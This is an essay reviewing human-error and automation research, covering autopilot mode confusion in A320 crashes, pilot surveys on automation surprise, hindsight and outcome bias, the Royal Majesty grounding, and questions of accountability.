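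They tried to correct the mode instead. If they had switched off both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering, the A320 would have gone back to controlling speed with the engines. The pilot flying turned his off, but the check pilot pointed out that his own was still on, and it apparently stayed on. Knowing the name of the mode did not protect them, because they also had to notice that the speed was falling and know how to leave the mode.

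Bhat blamed the crash on what the pilots "did not do" in 25 seconds, and criticised them for looking for the cause when they should have pushed the levers. This is a weak explanation because it doesn't say why they failed to push them. The criticism does identify a real difference between the pilots and the physicians with the drug pump, who treated the falling pressure before they understood it. But the physicians had noticed the problem, while neither pilot said anything about the falling speed. The A320's thrust levers stay still when the automation changes the thrust, so the pilots lacked a cue that many other airliners provide. However, Bhat's inquiry found the speed display excellent, so poor feedback can't be the whole explanation.

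### How often automation surprises pilots

Two crashes are little evidence of how common these surprises are. Woods and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Sarter and Woods, which found that one of the main difficulties was keeping track of mode changes that did not immediately follow a person's own input. Sarter and Woods associated automation surprises with three conditions: the system acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

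A later survey asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts estimated from the answers that a pilot has about three such experiences a year, rarely with serious consequences. One pilot described loading a new approach into the flight computer during an approach, after which the aircraft could turn back towards the starting point.

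De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the problem to people who trust automation too much and stop checking it. Rankin, Woltjer and Field think pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when the two no longer fit. De Boer and Dekker derived three tests:

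- *Trust.* If excessive trust were the problem, a surprise should reduce it considerably. Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% reported no change, and only 9% put their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale.
- *Discovery.* Overtrusting pilots should need an alarm or a colleague to alert them. But 89% said they had noticed the problem themselves.
- *Cause.* Pilots could name several causes. 63% chose a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge about the system. Only 12% chose too much trust.

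De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour the second explanation, but the evidence seems weaker than that. Their statistical tests show that the answers were not spread evenly over the options, but don't compare the two explanations. Pilots can't report surprises they never noticed, so we should expect most of the reported ones to have been noticed by the person reporting them. People may also be reluctant to admit that they trusted a machine too much.

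The survey's result on causes depends on how De Boer and Dekker reinterpret the most common answer, that a system had malfunctioned. They argue that aircraft systems are so reliable that most pilots who gave this answer had probably misunderstood a system that was working. This is plausible, but it is not what those pilots said. Without the reinterpretation, the comparison is between 19% for lack of knowledge and 12% for too much trust. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports. The survey is probably better evidence of how often surprises occur than of why they occur.

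### Fewer modes and better feedback

Woods and colleagues would start by removing unnecessary modes. Software makes modes easy to add, and they let a manufacturer sell one device to many kinds of customer. But users have to learn every mode and remember which one is active, and many cope by using only a few.

They also want displays that draw attention to changes. Most devices show the current mode as a short label, which helps only a person who thinks to look at it. A sound or vibration could announce a change, just as a shaking control column warns of a stall in many aircraft. A display could also show what the automation will do next. At Bangalore, that might have been more useful than the label, which the check pilot had evidently read.

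After the Strasbourg crash, the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) proposed similar improvements. The Commission wanted the target value shown on the pilots' main display, unambiguous units in the window, and a study of how to show the vertical path as clearly as the map shows the horizontal one. Changing "-33" to "-3300" was presumably the easiest of these to make. Woods and colleagues warn against fixing one confusion at a time, because the next accident may involve a different pair of modes.

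A more ambitious idea is to make automation behave like a good team member, whose activities the others can follow. Under "management by consent", for example, every crew member must agree to a mode change before it takes effect. But Woods and colleagues point out that checking every input brings back much of the work that automation should have removed. Devices that block wrong actions have a related problem, because a device that can't infer what the user intends would have to question almost everything.

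Woods and colleagues recommend testing equipment with practitioners in situations that go beyond the textbook. This is sensible but may not be enough, because even a demanding test can miss rare combinations of events. Before the A320 entered service, crews flew 50 certification flights with scenarios that included malfunctions and heavy workloads. Observers recorded 81 crew errors, and the analysts attributed none to confusing mode displays.

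### How automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods argue that automating a task also changes the work that remains. They therefore reject the method in which engineers list what people and machines each do best and divide the tasks accordingly. That method follows from the usual case for automation, which treats it as a substitution in which the machine takes over a task and the person has that much less to do.

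With an autopilot, pilots no longer have to hold a descent by hand, but they have to choose a mode, enter a target, remember which mode is active and watch for changes. Much of this extra work comes during the approach, when they are already busy. Automation also makes new errors possible. With a simple device, a person has to do something for an error to occur, but a person supervising an automated system can also err by failing to step in. Dekker's eighth question is whether we can automate human error out of the system. If this argument is right, automation will replace some errors with others.

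This is a convincing criticism of relying on lists alone, because designers can't use a list to work out whether pilots will be able to follow what the machine is doing. But designers still have to decide who does what, and it is useful to know which tasks people do badly.

Automation can be worth using even if it introduces new kinds of error. One example is the ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. In the five years before 1975, when US regulators began to require it, large US airliners flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year. According to the FAA, there were no more than two such accidents in any year from 1975 to 1989, and none in most years after 1978. Other improvements may have contributed, but at least 35 crews reported confidentially that the warning had prevented an accident.

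Air Inter had not yet fitted such a system to its A320s. French rules did not require it, and French tests in the 1970s had produced many false alarms. The system might have saved the crew at Strasbourg, whom another automated system may have confused. At Bangalore, the automatic protection commanded full thrust about a second before the pilot did, but both were too late.

These examples concern warnings and emergency protections, so they don't show that extra autopilot modes made flying safer. The Dutch survey does suggest that the everyday danger is small. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights, and 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state. Woods and colleagues object only to the clumsy use of automation, so none of this refutes them. They ask how designers should balance the harm from mode errors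 against the benefits of more functions, but don't answer the question.

### Two papers on AI

Researchers have started to apply this work to artificial intelligence but have so far borrowed little of it. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, mention automation surprise in one clause, as a name for systems that behave differently than workers expect. They explain workplace incidents by a mismatch between the traits workers want from an AI system and the traits it has, such as an imaginative system for a lawyer who needs precision. They attribute 74% of these mismatches to developers, which Woods and colleagues would treat as a reason to investigate the developers' constraints. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Dekker's idea of drift towards failure to organisations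 that underestimate risk and neglect maintenance. They also recommend assuming that operators act in good faith on the information they have, which is close to local rationality, yet they call humans "often the most hazardous components" of a system. Neither paper is specifically about people supervising AI, where the work on mode errors and weak feedback would seem most useful.

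## A ship aground and a biased jury: how error is attributed

People usually attribute an accident to someone at the sharp end. Woods and colleagues gave four reasons for this in 1994.

Operators are easy to find because someone like a ship's captain or an anaesthetist was there when the accident happened, and their job included preventing it. Tracing the causes back any further is also hard, because an investigator would have to reconstruct what the operator saw and thought. Most investigators lack the detail to do that, so they work backwards from the damage until they reach someone who could have acted differently.

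A more surprising reason is that operators are good at their work. They prevent so many failures that people come to regard the technology itself as safe, so a rare accident seems to come from the operator. Finally, the investigator already knows the outcome. Woods and colleagues add in a footnote that when someone claims something should have been obvious, hindsight bias is "virtually always present". That goes too far, since some things are obvious at the time, but experiments do support the milder claim that knowing an outcome distorts judgement.

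### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it ended badly. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook acknowledge that they use "hindsight bias" loosely for both.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some did not know the result, while others read that one of the four had occurred. Fischhoff varied which outcome he presented as true, so the effect could not come from one outcome being more plausible. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further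 experiment, he asked people who knew the result to answer as if they did not, and they still rated it too likely.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested outcome bias in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone badly. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28, which is a large effect among specialists judging their own field. Woods and colleagues write that the reviewers "consistently" rated care with a bad outcome as substandard, but this overstates the result, since a shift of about 30 points implies that many reviewers would have given the same verdict either way.

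Recent studies have replicated both biases. Chen and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments in 2021 with about 900 people and found the effect again. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated an experiment by Baron and Hershey in which people judge a physician's decision to operate. Participants rated the decision higher when the patient lived, even if they thought outcomes should not count.

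Woods and colleagues say that a decision's outcome is irrelevant to its quality. They are right if the reviewer knows everything the decision-maker knew, as in Caplan's written cases. Real investigators often know less, and in those cases a bad outcome is at least a reason to look more closely.

According to Woods and colleagues, telling people to ignore the outcome does not remove the bias, and neither does warning them about it. Strongly discrediting the outcome can help, but an investigator can't realistically do that when the jury knows the aircraft crashed. The most successful method is to make people consider other outcomes, by explaining how each could have happened or by listing reasons for and against it. An investigator might, for example, write out how the same decisions could have ended harmlessly.

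### What similar practitioners would have done

To call a decision defective, a reviewer also needs a standard to compare it with. Written procedures are the obvious choice, but they leave a lot out. For example, a senior anaesthetist summed up one hospital's policy on emergency Caesareans as "Our policy is to do the right thing".

Following a procedure can also be the worse choice. In a flight simulation by Sarter and Woods, one fuel tank held too little fuel and its gauge was broken. Crews who managed their fuel in the standard way lost an engine and a hydraulic system. One flight engineer worried about the broken gauge and used a non-standard arrangement. Judged by the procedures, this was an error, but it avoided all the trouble the researchers had planned.

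In 1990, De Keyser and Woods proposed asking what similar practitioners would have thought and done, and called this the *neutral observer criterion*. The investigator finds people with comparable experience, gives them the information available at each point in the incident but not the outcome, and asks what they think is happening and what they would do next. Their answers show a range of reasonable responses and may also reveal conflicts between goals that the procedures don't account for.

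This is fairer than asking what the investigator would have done, but it takes a lot of work, and the outcome of a famous accident is hard to hide. People who know they are in a study will probably also be more alert than a crew on an ordinary night.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

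About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading and doesn't account for wind or current. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and then displayed "DR" and "SOL". Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), who reconstructed the voyage from the crew's side in *On Your Watch*, note that these letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a receiver behind a curtain at the back of the bridge.

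The autopilot kept using the bad positions. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot also had an alarm that would sound if the GPS position differed from its own dead-reckoning position by more than 200 metres. Both positions were now based on the same speed and compass readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. For more than a day, wind and sea pushed the ship off its route while the radar map showed it on course.

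The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the radar map and was not an independent check. A second receiver nearby, which used radio signals from land, had the right position. There were also clues from outside the ship in the last few hours.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
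| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appears where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be | Chief officer takes it for that buoy, but sun glare prevents him from confirming it by eye |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights | Second officer, now on watch, acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a "cruise boat" | Unclear whether the second officer heard |
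| About 21:20 | The second buoy is due | Second officer does not see it |
| 21:45 and about 22:00 | Master asks whether he has seen the second buoy | Second officer says yes both times |
| Shortly after 22:10 | Lookout reports blue and white water ahead | Second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:25 | Ship runs aground | |

The NTSB gave four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. Lützhöft and Dekker complain that such reports end up blaming people for not trying hard enough. This is a little unfair to the NTSB, which examined the design at length and made recommendations to both manufacturers.

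But their reconstruction makes the officers' behaviour easier to understand. The chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the buoy. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck, but it seemed to confirm his position. The second officer then took over from a colleague with more than 20 years at sea and had no obvious reason to doubt him. He reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. Officers normally do this near land to see more detail, but at 12 miles he would have detected Nantucket.

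Lützhöft and Dekker go too far when they write that the crew overlooked the warnings because "there were no warnings". The master's standing orders were to report a missing buoy. Each clue may have an innocent explanation, but within two hours the second officer needed one for the lights, another for the buoy and another for the white water. This looks like the "Everything is O.K." kind of fixation.

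His false report is harder to excuse. He told the master he had seen the buoy, and later testified that he did so because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have meant the same as reporting that the ship had passed its position. That explains why he was not worried, but the master had asked whether he had *seen* it. The NTSB's view that he deliberately misinformed the master seems closer to the facts. A true answer at 21:45 would have given the master 40 minutes to check the position.

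If we ask what similar practitioners would have done, the missed GPS display looks like a weakness in the system, because the master and all three watch officers missed it. But they had picked up their habits on the same ship, so officers from other ships would make a better comparison. We have no similar evidence that other officers would have reported a buoy they had not seen.

### "Lost situation awareness" and "complacency"

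Dekker complains that terms such as "complacency" and "lost situation awareness" only rename the outcome. Another investigator might have used both to explain what these officers did. But saying that the second officer lost situation awareness does not explain why the wrong position seemed right to that officer. Complacency is a circular explanation for the officers' failure to check the GPS if that failure is the only evidence that they were complacent.

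Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticize such terms, using complacency as their main example. They argue that the terms replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They would rather study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

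Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific constructs. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness and distinguish it from performance. One common method is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask people what is happening. In a simulation of the Royal Majesty's voyage, this would have revealed the officers' mistake hours before the ship ran aground, so situation awareness can be more than a name for the outcome.

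Complacency researchers have also made predictions that could have proved wrong. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks at once while an automated system monitored an engine for faults. When the automation had been constantly reliable, people caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. Lützhöft and Dekker themselves write that the ship's officers monitored the automation less effectively because it had worked well for so long. Their explanation is very close to what Parasuraman means by complacency, without the suggestion of laziness.

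The reply succeeds as a defence of the research, because a researcher who freezes a simulation finds out what people believe by asking them. But Dekker's objection still applies to an investigator who measured nothing and infers a loss of awareness from the accident itself.

*Broken components versus broken systems* takes a third position. It accepts that Dekker would be right if situation awareness were a component that breaks inside one person, but argues that awareness is distributed and that systems lose it. This fits the Royal Majesty quite well, because the GPS data was marked invalid but the mark never reached the officers at the main console. But "the system lost situation awareness" would explain just as little if the investigator did not find out why the mark never reached them.

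### Counting errors

Dekker makes a similar objection to error counts, including the one in his joke about doctors and gun owners. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The higher figure is 0.14 deaths for each of the country's 700,000 physicians. About 80 million gun owners accounted for 1,500 accidental gun deaths a year, or roughly 0.00002 deaths per owner. By this calculation, doctors are about 7,500 times as dangerous as gun owners.

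The comparison is absurd partly because doctors treat sick people all day, while most guns are rarely in use. A better denominator could correct for that, but Dekker's objection to the numerator would remain. He argues that errors are not objects to be counted, because somebody has to decide that a death resulted from an error, usually knowing that the patient died. Caplan's experiment supports him, since reviewers rated the same care very differently depending on the injury. Dekker also points out that people use "human error" for a judgment, a cause, a process or an effect, so two totals may not count the same thing.

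Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US road safety agency assigned 94% of crashes to the driver, and that others took this to mean human error caused 94% of serious accidents.

Still, there is a good case for classifying errors. The psychologist Robert Helmreich had observers sit in cockpits on ordinary flights and record errors and how the crews dealt with them. This doesn't require an accident, so it avoids much of the problem of hindsight. Fitts and Jones needed many reports of pilots confusing controls to see that the fault lay in the design, because one report would have suggested a careless pilot. Woods and colleagues also classify errors, and argue that a category such as mode error lets researchers compare cases instead of treating them as anecdotes. Woods and Cook add that researchers can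 often predict what kind of error people will make, though they are bad at predicting when or how often.

Dekker is therefore right about totals that are supposed to show how much harm people cause, but he has not shown that all counting is useless. For example, a designer can learn what to fix by counting how often pilots grab the wrong lever in a particular cockpit.

Read and colleagues conclude that research on human error has been useful, but that the field should now study failures of whole systems. They say the debate is still unresolved after more than thirty years and that systems thinking has yet to reach the media or the courts. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and treat variation in how people work as indispensable, because it makes up for gaps in designs and procedures. But the flight engineer's fuel arrangement and the second officer's false report both departed from the rules,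 and someone still has to distinguish one kind of departure from the other.

### Accountability

The tenth question in *Ten Questions About Human Error* is whether to hold people accountable for their mistakes. In his later book *Just Culture*, Dekker separates accountability from blame. He argues that people can account for what they did and help prevent a repeat, and that blaming them makes this less likely.

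Explaining why an action made sense to the person who took it does not justify the action. We can find out why someone drove home drunk and still condemn it. So the new view does not excuse negligence, though it may seem to imply that nobody is ever at fault. Woods and colleagues also accept that some actions are clearly erroneous. However, their advice is about investigating accidents, and it gives an employer or a court little help in deciding when an error deserves a penalty.

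Asking what similar practitioners would have done offers a partial answer. Reason later recommended a similar comparison, the "substitution test", for deciding whether someone deserves blame. If a comparable colleague might well have done the same, punishing the individual makes little sense. Dekker is wary of such tests because he thinks who draws the line between acceptable and blameworthy conduct matters more than where it is drawn, and a prosecutor may well draw it differently from a panel of ship's officers. That seems a good reason to include practitioners in the decision, but it doesn't seem a good reason to avoid deciding.

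The test can also be too lenient when a whole industry has a bad habit. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, two tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, then lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Majesty Cruise Line dismissed the second officer after the grounding. It was fair to hold him responsible for the false report, but the company had not bought the training the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The installer had also left the GPS receiver's external alarm unconnected, so a more honest officer would have had no louder warning that the satellite signal was gone.
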